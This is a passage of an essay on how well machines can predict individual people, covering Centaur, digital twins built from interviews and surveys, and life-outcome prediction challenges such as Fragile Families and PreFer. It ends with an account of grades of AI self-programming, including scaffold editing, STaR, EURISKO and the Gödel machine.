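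Whoever is right, Mary is human, so the gap she faces can't be unique to machines. It lies between those who have had an experience and those who haven't. Nagel remarks that he can't access the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that presumably that person can't access his. If Ruth's husband has never lived alone, he may not know what unpacking in an empty flat in Bristol would be like for her, while a friend who moved out after a divorce has a better idea.

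People have an advantage here over any machine that has no experiences. They have similar bodies and lives, so their own feelings are a reasonable guide to other people's. Those feelings can still mislead them, since the friend may have loved her empty flat and Ruth might hate hers. It is an open question whether a machine could ever have experiences. Landgrebe and Smith say it could not, because they think consciousness, like the rest of the mind, cannot be modelled mathematically.

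Someone who has never had an experience may still be able to predict accurately how others will respond to it. If a physical account of people includes everything that makes them speak and act, Mary could have predicted from inside her room every word another prisoner would say on seeing his first tomato.

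## How well do machines predict what a particular person will say or choose?

The thought experiment assumes that Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, but real machines have to work from the records people leave behind. Researchers have mostly used these records in two ways. Some train a language model on the results of many psychology experiments, so that it learns how people tend to choose. Others give a language model one person's answers to a long interview or questionnaire and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

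### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a program that predicts people's choices in any psychology experiment that someone can describe in words. The team built it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. These came from Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments, all turned into text by the team, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The text gives her instructions and then records that she pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and pressed B again and won a point. Training scored Centaur only on its predictions of the choices, not of the rest of the text.

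Binz and colleagues kept one participant in ten out of the training data and tested Centaur on those people. For each choice they calculated

penalty = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model had given to the option the person went on to choose. A model that is certain and right has a penalty of 0, and one that gives even odds to two options has a penalty of 0.69. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for the cognitive models that psychologists had developed for particular kinds of experiment. Turned back into probabilities, these figures mean that Centaur typically gave about 64 percent to what the person actually did, against 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the cognitive models. The margin is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where the team had one to compare. Each specialised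 model covers only its own subject. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan.

Centaur also did fairly well on experiments missing from its training data, Psych-101. That data includes a game in which spaceships fly to other planets in search of treasure. When a different study replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur assigned a probability of about 60 percent to people's actual choices, compared with 54 percent for the cognitive model. The training data also included games with two slot machines or more than three, but none with exactly three. In a three-option game, Centaur gave about 66 percent to the actual choice, while the cognitive model gave 38 percent, little better than guessing. The team had deliberately left out all studies of logical reasoning, and on logic questions Centaur gave about 19 percent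 to the answer each person chose. This was an improvement on Llama's 15 percent, but it still left most of the probability on other answers.

In all these tests, Centaur's only information about a person was her earlier choices in the same experiment. If Ruth played the slot machines, Centaur could use her first 39 rounds to predict the fortieth. That is a prediction about an individual, but Psych-101 leaves out her age, personality and circumstances. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also say that the participants come mainly from rich Western countries.

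### Does Centaur model the mind?

Many cognitive scientists accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it tells us much about how people think. Some suspect that it succeeds by a shortcut. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. First they deleted the instructions and kept the round-by-round record. Then they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, regardless of the other text. Finally they deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of letters.

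Without the instructions, and with the misleading ones, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the string of letters, it beat them on two. It always did worse than with the original text, so the context made some difference. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last choice or to alternate.

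The misleading instructions may not be a fair test. Centaur is meant to predict what people do, and the record showed people pressing other keys, so the instruction to output J was bad evidence about the next choice and a good forecaster would have ignored it. The result with the string of letters is harder to dismiss. On two tasks Centaur predicted choices better than a theory of how people respond to rewards, although its input no longer mentioned any rewards, so it can't have been using the considerations that the people used. A person's habit of repeating themselves is a legitimate clue to what they will choose, but like Ruth's gym membership, it isn't an explanation.

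There is also evidence that Centaur learned more than habits of this kind. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine published studies of how programmers read code. The programmers did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would print or rating how readable it was, and nothing in Psych-101 closely resembles these tasks. Centaur's predictions matched their answers better than Llama's did. When the researchers removed parts of the input, they found that Centaur benefited more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on the person's previous answers. One would expect the reverse if fine-tuning had taught Centaur only to continue a string of letters.

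However, Centaur's good predictions don't show that it works as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the assumption that a system works as people do because it predicts their behaviour well. They gave some information about the structure of the spaceship game to other language models that hadn't been trained on human choices in it. These models predicted the choices nearly as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If quite different systems make nearly the same predictions, we can't tell from the predictions which of them, if any, resembles a human mind.

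Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism. Any serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling an event more easily the longer ago it happened. Centaur would have learned either pattern if the data had contained it, so its success doesn't explain why people show the patterns they do. I find no good answer to this objection in Centaur's predictions, since a system that could have fitted nearly any results does little to show that it explains them by fitting the real ones.

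Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, add that Centaur never takes part in an experiment. It reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and continues the story. They imagine a demon comparing Centaur's tasks across all 12,720 pairs of experiments and finding the tasks identical in every pair, because only the story changes. They conclude that Centaur is not a general model of cognition, but this is no objection to using it as a forecaster. A friend can guess whether Ruth will move to Bristol for the job without taking the job themselves.

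Some of the complaints about Centaur concern its predictions. Science (2025) reported that critics had found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. People can usually hold about seven digits in mind, so Centaur predicts wrongly, as well as explaining behavior badly, when it simulates someone repeating a much longer list. This suggests that Centaur has not learned the limits of human memory in a way that carries over to unusual versions of a task. Several critics, including Bowers and colleagues (2025) in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, still regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource.

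Binz and colleagues concede part of the critics' case. They call a predictive model a first step, and say the next step is to translate it into a unified theory of cognition. They suggest looking inside Centaur for hypotheses about how people process information, which psychologists could then test on people. They also used Centaur to improve an explicit model of how people choose between products. According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier draft claimed that Centaur was already the first true unified model of cognition, and the published version is more modest.

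### Agents made from interviews

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that stands in for one particular person. The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park, Simile's co-founder, and his colleagues. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises their method. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours. Park's team put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt and asked the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later.

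The second round of answers matters because people are inconsistent. If Ruth gives the same answer both times to only 80 questions in 100, it seems unreasonable to expect a machine to match all 100. Park and his colleagues therefore divided the agent's accuracy by the person's own:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the agent gets right) / (share the person repeats)

An agent that matched 68 of Ruth's answers would score 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, and those that also had survey answers scored 0.86. The agents scored 0.80 on a standard personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games, in which people decide how to share or risk money.

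It is tempting to read 0.85 as "85 percent of the way to a perfect model of the person", but a score of 1 is not perfection. Suppose that Ruth's settled answer to some question is yes, and that on any given day she says no with probability 0.2. Two of her answers agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

while a machine that always predicts yes is right with probability 0.8. Its normalised accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. A machine can beat Ruth's own consistency because it doesn't have her off days.

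The score also doesn't show how much of the agent's success depends on anything particular to Ruth. Agents given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and region, scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.83 for agents given a two-hour interview. The interview brought a worthwhile gain, but agents achieved most of the score without it.

### Accuracy without knowledge of the person

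Olivier Toubia and his colleagues made a public set of twins, called Twin-2K-500, from 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Their twins got about 72 percent accuracy on questions held back from the prompt, or 88 percent of the participants' own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited people from this group to take part in 19 new studies. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, including how willing they were to share a news article and how likely they were to apply for a certain job. The measure was

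accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833.

This measure is generous to a machine that can't tell people apart. Suppose that answers to a question spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, and that the machine guesses 3 for everybody. It is two points out for a fifth of the people, one point out for another fifth, exactly right for a fifth, and then one and two points out again. The average gap is

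(2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2

and the range is 4, so the accuracy is 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. Random answers would score 0.60. The machine has gained ten points by learning where the middle of the scale is.

Correlation across people instead measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. It is 1 if any increase in people's answers comes with a proportional increase in their twins' answers, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The guesses of the machine that always guesses 3 don't correlate with people's answers. Twins can also have high correlation but low accuracy. If three people answer 3, 4 and 5 and their twins answer 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 but the accuracy is only 0.50.

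Peng and colleagues report both measures for twins with different amounts of information:

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be chance. By this measure, adding hundreds of a person's answers about personality, reasoning and preferences to her demographics did not detectably improve predictions, and the demographics themselves added very little to a model that had no information about her. The correlations show that the full record did help somewhat to distinguish people, but 0.197 is low. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people had given the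 higher answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Park's group had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone who is asked how much they like their friends, their job and the hospital's parking charges will rate friends highest and parking charges lowest. A machine that gave the average answer to each question would therefore correlate closely with Ruth's answers while treating her exactly like everybody else. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

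The twins were not especially good at predicting the group, either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking eight or ten people. Their mistakes about individuals didn't cancel out, because many were in the same direction. For example, the twins were too rational and represented some political views better than others.

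### What the twins miss

Low correlations might mean only that people answer partly at random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated this possibility from the others by treating each answer as a sum:

answer = question average + person's general tendency + person's particular view + noise

Suppose people on average rate their agreement with "I would move to another city for a better job" at 60 out of 100. Ruth tends to answer 5 points higher than others whatever the question. She is also unusually attached to home, which takes off 35 points here, and she is in a good mood that day, which adds 2. Her answer is 60 + 5 − 35 + 2 = 32. If she answers again a month later, her mood will have changed but she will still be attached to home. Asking people the same question again therefore shows how much of their answers is noise, such as the effect of mood.

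Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the question averages, 38.8 percent was noise, 6.4 percent came from people's general tendencies, and 54.8 percent came from their stable views on particular questions. So more than 60 percent of the variation was in principle predictable. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the part that came from those stable views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of it, so human inconsistency doesn't explain the twins' poor result.

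Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a simple rule that predicts each person will give the average of everyone else's answers to that question. The rule beat the language model in all four datasets they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The rule has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question. When there are no such answers, as when a company wants opinions on a product nobody has seen, a language model's guess at the average may be useful. But the rule uses no information about the individual, so a twin that can't beat it has not been shown to add any.

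More information about the person helped somewhat. Across the 19 studies, the model explained 0.10 percent of the variation around the averages with no information, 2.19 percent with demographics, and 4.44 percent with the full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did worse than the older GPT-4.1, so greater general ability doesn't seem to make a model better at this task. Neither was still among the most capable models by late 2026, and a later one may do better.

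The models' predictions are weak partly because they use the records poorly. When Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical regression to the same records, it accounted for 9 percent of the variation in the 19 studies and 15 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with about 5 percent for the language model. The comparison was unequal because the regression could learn from other participants' answers to the question, but it does show that the records contained two or three times as much usable information about individuals as the twins extracted.

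On the 19 studies, fine-tuning on people's answers made the twins' answers almost as varied as people's, raising their typical spread from 63 percent of the human spread to 93 percent. But the fine-tuned twins captured less than half as much of each person's particular views as before.

### Which questions suit a twin

Twins do much better on some topics than on others. On ten questions about whether people supported various policies, the model in Ahn and colleagues' analysis recovered about a quarter of the particular views. On 29 other questions it recovered less than 1 percent, although people's views on them were almost as stable. This is presumably because opinions about policy correlate with party and ideology, which the survey records contain, while little in those records indicates how someone will react to a puzzle about probabilities.

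The most favourable recent result fits this pattern. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a 41-year-old household survey that wasn't designed for this purpose, and tested 500 participants on 183 questions that the twins had not received. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, only slightly above what Peng's group had found, but the best correlation across people was 0.590. On the bell-curve assumption, a correlation that high would identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 70 percent of the time. These results somewhat overstate performance because they were the best from 60 combinations of model and method, but the gap between 0.590 and the 0.197 from Peng's group is too large to be explained by selection alone. The panel covers work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and such facts depend on one another. For example,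 knowing that someone has two small children and a full-time job makes it easier to predict how she spends her evenings. Peng's group had asked about new situations that the earlier answers often didn't cover.

Digital twins do especially badly on questions that people reason badly about. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 tasks from research on judgement. Accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent, but most correlations across people between the twins' answers and the real ones were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Of 16 well-known effects that the human participants showed, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 and the other models between 5 and 7. In one task, where the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely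 outcome, only 30 percent of people did so, but every model did. People asked how many African countries there are give answers closer to a number they have just been shown, but three of the models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54.

A model that gives right answers is poorly suited to predicting people who give wrong ones, unless it has also learned what mistakes people make. Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, including mistakes. Most twins run on commercial assistants, which their makers train to be helpful and correct after initial training. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Binz's group built a larger successor to Psych-101, called Psych-201, and used it to show that this later stage of training makes models from several families less like people. Describing a person to an assistant did not improve its predictions of individuals in those experiments.

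Twins may also fail to adjust when circumstances change. Zhang and Ma used a survey that followed people through the Covid pandemic, and gave the models the date and information about what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the events, but their predictions hardly improved. DeepSeek V4-Flash stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 percent accurate whatever information it was given.

More data of the same kind will probably not fix these faults. In the German study, the least informative quarter of the survey questions added little to the twins' performance. When Zhang and Ma had twins fill in a personality questionnaire, a selection of the answers most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the entire record. If the same holds for job offers, ten minutes of questions about Ruth's mother would help predict her reply to the hospital more than another 500 answers about prices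 and puzzles.

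## How much of a person's life can be foreseen, and how much of the error is chance?

Digital twins mostly answer questions that people could answer themselves on the same day, but we often want to know about something further off. Ruth's bank may want to know whether she will still have a job in six years, and Ruth may wonder whether she will have a child by then. Her present opinions are only a small part of the answer, because so much can happen in between.

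*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study of children born in large cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 facts about each family, which interviewers had collected between the child's birth and age nine. The outcomes came from the survey at age 15 and included the child's school grades, material hardship in the household, and whether a parent had lost a job.

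The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is what happened to family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. A score of 0.19 means that the squared error fell by 19 percent, so the typical miss shrank by only about 10 percent, since √0.81 = 0.9. A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so the children who surprised one team tended to surprise the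 others.

### Error that no method can remove

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) split prediction error into two parts. Suppose that a hundred women have exactly the same record as Ruth, down to the last fact, and that 24 of them will have a child within three years. No method can tell these women apart, so the best forecast for each is 0.24. If a birth counts as 1 and no birth as 0, the average squared error is 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.18. A worse method that forecasts 0.34 for all of them adds 0.10² = 0.01. In general,

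E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

where X stands for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, which comes from differences in outcome among people with identical records. The other term is the learning error, which shrinks if the method improves or learns from more people.

"Irreducible" sounds final, but it isn't. Suppose somebody asks the hundred women whether they intend to have a child soon. Twenty say yes, and 16 of them have one. Eighty say no, and 8 of them have one. The best forecasts are now 0.8 and 0.1, and the irreducible error is

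0.2 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.10

Error can be called irreducible only relative to a stated set of information. In one case, adding the answer to a single question removed more than 40 percent of an error that no method could reduce without it. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, complain mainly that researchers call error irreducible without stating what information they are assuming. They reserve the word "aleatoric" for randomness that would remain even if someone had measured everything relevant perfectly and found the true relationship between those facts and the outcome. All other error is "epistemic", meaning that more knowledge could remove it. It may come from a poor model, a badly measured outcome, or facts that are missing or badly measured.

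Collecting more facts about each person can make predictions worse, however. Even if all 12,942 facts were answers to yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² different records, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived. Hardly any two families would share a record, so a program can't predict what will happen to a family by looking up others with the same record. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and let them matter only singly or in pairs, the teams would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families. New facts reduce the irreducible error, as Lundberg and colleagues explain, but they may increase the learning error by more.

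### What the records left out

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Her father died after the last survey that the teams could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and dropped out. Charles attended an online school and did well while he worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term that happened to count for the study, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

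In other cases, the decisive facts existed before the prediction was made, but nobody had recorded them properly. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. No survey question covered such a neighbour, and Lola's grades were much higher than predicted. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Children whose mothers were only distant were grouped under the same answer, but Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

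These stories are plausible, but it is easy to explain something after it has happened. Xu and colleagues quote a saying among economists that no theory can predict a crisis but theories that explain one are everywhere. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades. To show that a neighbour like Lola's matters in general, researchers would have to collect data on neighbours in advance and check whether the predictions improve. The interviewers did not find a short list of questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

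### Four hundred and eighty-four outcomes

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, so it may have missed parts of life that are easier to foresee. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same American study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast on school days. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, one could score best by luck, so they chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

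The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everybody. It did much better on a few outcomes, scoring 0.63 on whether the parent looking after the child was married to the other parent, 0.62 on the child's height, and 0.53 on household income.

Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, which in weather forecasting means a forecast's score minus the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Meteorologists subtract the rule's score because the rule alone can often predict dry weather correctly. In this study, the simple rule was a regression on the single most informative fact. The median gain over it was 0.01, and only 0.06 even among the best-predicted tenth of outcomes.

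Height seemed to be an exception. Predictions from the child's sex alone, the most informative fact, scored 0.33, while the best of the thousands of models scored 0.62, a gain of 0.29. But when the researchers added how tall the child had been for their age at nine, a regression on these two facts also scored 0.62.

The 0.03 figure doesn't measure how predictable life is, because the outcomes were whatever the study happened to have recorded, including whether the home was dark inside and whether the teenager seemed nervous to the interviewer. R² also understates how useful predictions of rare events can be. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the outcomes in the Challenge differed greatly in how common they were, which makes their scores hard to compare. Only 6 percent of families in the training data had been evicted, for example. Suppose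 a model correctly identified a tenth of the families as having a 24 percent risk of eviction and the rest as having a 4 percent risk. It would be very useful for a housing charity to know which families were six times as likely to lose their homes, but the model's R² would be only about 0.06.

Cantrell and colleagues mention other limits. The study includes many poor families, the predictions reach six years ahead, and newer methods might do better than the standard ones they used. They have analysed only half of the families so far and are keeping the other half for a final check. The test was easier than real use in one way, because the models learned from and predicted children of the same generation, while a welfare office has to apply old patterns to new families.

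### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition called PreFer, which had far more data. Its 147 researchers used information from 2020 or earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. All the teams worked with a survey covering subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. It provided 987 people with known outcomes to learn from and 395 to test on. Twelve teams also used government registers of income, education, jobs, housing and family ties for the whole population, including about 5.9 million people in this age group.

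The score, F1, combines precision, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with recall, the share of actual parents whom the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best model: precision | 91% | 55% |
| Best model: recall | 66% | 64% |
| Best model: F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
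| F1 from stated intentions alone | 0.64 | Intentions not recorded |
| F1 from basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 if one predicts a child for everybody | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The bottom row follows from the shares at the top, and it shows that the demographic baseline was easy to beat. The baseline was a regression on age, sex, partner, education and existing children, and it predicted a birth only when it estimated the chance at above one half. Few people have so high a chance, so it missed most of the people who went on to have a child. Several teams instead chose the cut-off that gave the best F1. The winners tripled the baseline's score in both contests, but some of that gain probably came from the cut-off.

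Stated intentions were much harder to beat. A regression on one variable, whether and when people said they intended to have a child, outscored 62 percent of the survey models. Two of the top models performed substantially worse when the researchers retrained them without the intention questions. This matters for Harari's prediction that algorithms will know people better than they know themselves, because the best model predicted better than stated intentions alone but needed those intentions as inputs.

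The registers covered about four thousand times as many people as the survey, but that didn't make up for the lack of these answers. Part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.59 arises because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both winning models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Two neural networks each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. One was a language model trained on life histories written out as text, and the other processed each life as a sequence of events.

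### Rolling the dice for conception

PreFer's most original part was an attempt to calculate how good the predictions could possibly have been. Suppose that Ruth and her husband decide to have a child and have a 5 percent chance of conceiving in any month. For a birth within three years, she has to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. The probability that she doesn't is

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

Of four couples with the same chances and the same determination, one will still be childless, and no questionnaire could have identified which.

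Sivak and colleagues built a simulated population on this principle. Only age, having a partner and wanting a child affected how the simulated people behaved. Couples who wanted a child began trying at once and never stopped. The computer then randomly drew each person's fertility, the month of conception, and whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth. It also assigned a few births to couples who didn't want a child, to represent failed contraception. The researchers then fitted a model using each person's age, partnership status and wish for a child. Since nothing else affected the simulated people's choices, all the model's errors were due to the random draws.

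This model reached an F1 of 0.94 on a population like the survey's if failed contraception caused 1 percent of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17 percent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. For the registers, the figures were 0.96 and 0.88. All four scores are well above what the teams achieved. To reach the upper limit of 0.86 to 0.94 in the survey, the teams' best model would have to identify between 83 and 99 percent of future parents instead of 66 percent, without more false alarms.

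The ceiling may be too low, because some of what the simulation left to chance might be predictable. Genes and the environment affect fertility, and better measurements of them could show which couples will conceive easily. Sivak and colleagues think the ceiling is more likely to be too high. Real couples hesitate, quarrel, separate and change their minds, and chance also affects their health and jobs, but the simulation includes none of this. Better methods therefore may not be able to close the whole gap between 0.76 and the ceiling.

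Most of this is a limit in practice, in the sense used earlier. A forecaster who knew the state of every relevant cell might be able to predict the month in which Ruth would conceive, unless physics is unpredictable in the way Aaronson considers. But nobody is likely to collect such data, so the limit may well last.

### What do low scores prove?

Low scores might mean that lives are unpredictable, that the data are too few or too poor, or that researchers recorded the wrong things. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what researchers must show before concluding that lives are unpredictable. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model tested to come close to the best possible one. The relevant facts must have been recorded, and the outcome must be well defined. The Fragile Families Challenge had varied models, but it had three times as many facts as families,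 and the interviews suggest that important facts were missing. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the Challenge doesn't show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. It supports the more modest claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people. They also mention a study of Americans in their forties that predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53, so the teenage years may be unusually hard to predict.

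PreFer makes it harder to attribute the prediction errors to having data on too few people. The winning register model improved little when trained on more than 100,000 people, and combining the best models brought no improvement. The top five register models all missed the same 21 percent of those who had a child. This suggests that the errors came from missing information or from chance, rather than from any particular method. These results don't separate the two, because a missing fact and a random event produce the same kind of error.

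The best evidence that researchers record the wrong things comes from sources that surveys usually leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases its finding on essays by people born in Britain in 1958. According to the study, one generation may not represent others, and successful prediction doesn't explain why the essays were so informative. One would also expect a child's writing to reveal ability and schooling more than anything else. An essay is much less likely to reveal who will lose a job, and even less likely to reveal whose father will die.

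Yan and Rahal go further, arguing that nobody can know how much of the present error is aleatoric, because nobody can know what people will one day be able to measure. They conclude that researchers cannot say how close a method is to the ceiling, and should speak only of what is predictable "with current data and technology". The wording has practical importance because a government that believed bad outcomes were unpredictable might stop trying to prevent them. Xu and colleagues instead recommend estimating ceilings to decide where effort is worthwhile. They say that if useful weather forecasts are possible for only ten days ahead, there is no point in spending heavily on monthly ones.

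Yan and Rahal are right that failure alone never reveals a ceiling, since an attempt could still succeed after 160 have failed. The simulation in PreFer instead starts from what doctors know about conception and works out how much error that knowledge implies for anyone who has only the three facts. The result is conditional, as Yan and Rahal say it must be, because it could change if the biology turned out to be more predictable than doctors think. A company can still conclude from it that no improvement in its software will let it predict births almost perfectly from a questionnaire.

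### Knowing the person and not the future

The randomness of conception limits every forecaster equally. Ruth's oldest friend may know that she wants a child, why she waited until her mother was better, and how she would take a miscarriage, but still can't say whether Ruth will have a baby within three years. A machine with the same knowledge would do no better. We wouldn't conclude from this that the friend doesn't understand Ruth. Similarly, even the complete model of Peters's gamble gave only the odds for any one player.

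Prediction can also succeed without any understanding of the person. The two facts that predicted a teenager's height reveal nothing about what she thinks or wants, and household income was fairly predictable too. These scores are therefore poor evidence of whether a model understands someone. A full model of a person, as defined at the start, would predict what she would do in any situation, but not which situations she will meet. A perfect model of Bella at nine would have predicted how she would react if her father died. It would still have got her grades wrong, because nothing about Bella could have revealed that he was going to die.

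Chance events don't explain every error. Charles chose to play video games in the basement, and his mother might have guessed what he would do there. A better model of him could perhaps have given reasonable odds on it too. Nobody has yet measured how much of the error in these studies comes from events like the death of Bella's father and how much from choices like Charles's.

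## What does a machine gain, and not gain, by rewriting its own program?

Self-programming systems may one day find better programs than people can write, so it matters how much of the error in predicting people a better program could remove. The forecasters could not have foreseen the death of Bella's father however they rewrote their programs, though a better program might have improved their prediction about Charles.

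### Grades of self-programming

A language model that writes code for its makers does not yet change itself. Engineers might ask it for a faster way to feed data to a network, check the result, and use it to train the next model. The next model is better partly because of the first model's work, but people chose the task and accepted the code.

An agent goes further when it edits its own tools and workflow. Most agents are language models inside ordinary software, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. The scaffold contains the agent's instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Suppose the hospital in Bristol uses an agent to forecast who will accept its job offers. The agent might rewrite its scaffold so that it always looks up how far a candidate would live from her parents. The language model wouldn't change, and the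 hospital could easily undo the edit.

Changing the weights, the network's adjustable numerical settings, alters the model itself. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The hospital's agent could likewise train on its forecasts that came true. Ren and colleagues describe changing the weights as slower than editing the scaffold but more stable, with gains that spread across tasks.

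A system might also change its procedure for improving itself, meaning how it generates changes, which ones it tests, or what it counts as success. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The lowest level covers programs that alter their code without getting better, such as viruses that keep changing form. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement makes a system better at improving itself, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think no deployed system has convincingly achieved it.

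Somebody or something also has to judge whether a change is an improvement. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat worked on EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and threw out the bad rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all of them study systems that still rely on a fixed outside test to judge improvement, mostly with people auditing the results.

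### Proving that a change will help

In 2003 Schmidhuber designed a machine that would need nobody to judge its changes. He called it the Gödel machine, because it reasons about its own code much as Gödel's sentence refers to itself. As he describes it in *Gödel Machines*, it would work roughly like this:

1. The machine starts with a program that solves problems, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs.
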